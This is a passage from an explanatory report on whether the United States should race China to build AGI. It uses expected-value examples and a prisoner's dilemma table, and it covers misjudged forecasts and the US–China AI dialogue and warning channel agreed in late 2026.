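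*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a report on a possible US government project to build AGI, takes a position in between. It accepts that stopping autocracies from dominating the world should be a priority, but recommends that the project keep measuring how hard AI is to control and be able to abandon the race. A board with legal authority would approve major training runs, and both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause.

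The break-even example shows why being able to stop racing is valuable. Suppose racing is equally likely to add one point of risk or seven. A government that can't stop faces four extra points on average, so racing isn't worth it. If the government could learn the true figure and stop if it was seven, the expected value would be 0.856, compared with 0.846 without racing. That assumes the government finds out in time and that stopping leaves it no worse off than if it had never raced.

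### Self-fulfilling and mistaken forecasts

So far, the example has treated China's behaviour as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose each country that races moves the odds eight points in its own favour and adds two points of risk. The expected value to the United States is then:

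| | China doesn't race | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US doesn't race** | 0.846 | 0.799 |
| **The US races** | 0.855 | 0.808 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets a slightly better result by racing. China has the same incentive if it values its own victory at 1 and an American one at 0.6. But if both race, each country's odds of winning are the same as if neither had, and the risk of catastrophe is 14% instead of 10%.

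The dilemma disappears if racing is dangerous enough. If each country that races adds five points of risk, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does. This is close to the paper's conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest.

American racing could also make China more likely to race. In the two-point example, racing benefits the United States only if it raises the chance that China races by less than 20 percentage points. Raising that chance from 20% to 80% would lower the expected value to the United States from 0.837 to 0.818.

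Forecasts of a race to AGI can be self-fulfilling. China doesn't appear to have a national project to reach AGI first. If American officials believe that it does and start one of their own, Beijing will have a much stronger reason to follow. A forecast of permanent American dominance could have the same effect on Beijing.

Overestimating a rival's progress can also make racing look better than it is. Suppose racing would raise America's chance of reaching AGI first to 95%. If Washington thinks its chance without racing is 75%, it should accept up to 7.3 extra percentage points of risk to race. If the true chance without racing is 93%, only 0.7 points would be justified, so Washington would accept up to about ten times the justified amount.

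The commission used the Manhattan Project as a model for winning a race, but the project began partly because scientists feared a German atomic bomb that Germany was nowhere near building. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could also misjudge each other's AI, each believing it was ahead, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are often unreliable.

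Talking to the other side might reduce such mistakes. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials think safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

### US–China talks in late 2026

The two governments have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to slow its development. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

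Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

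Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

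Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington moved to tighten its chip controls. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it is unclear what these include beyond the military rule. The leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

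Neither government appears to have announced that the separate AI talks planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unresolved issue is tariffs.

The warning channel and the military rule could help both countries whoever is ahead, so the case for them doesn't depend on a forecast of who will reach AGI first. In the break-even example, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth as much to the United States as raising its chance of being first by 2.6 points. But a channel with no announced staff or procedures may reduce the risk by far less. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030, and the countries have agreed to nothing close to that since.
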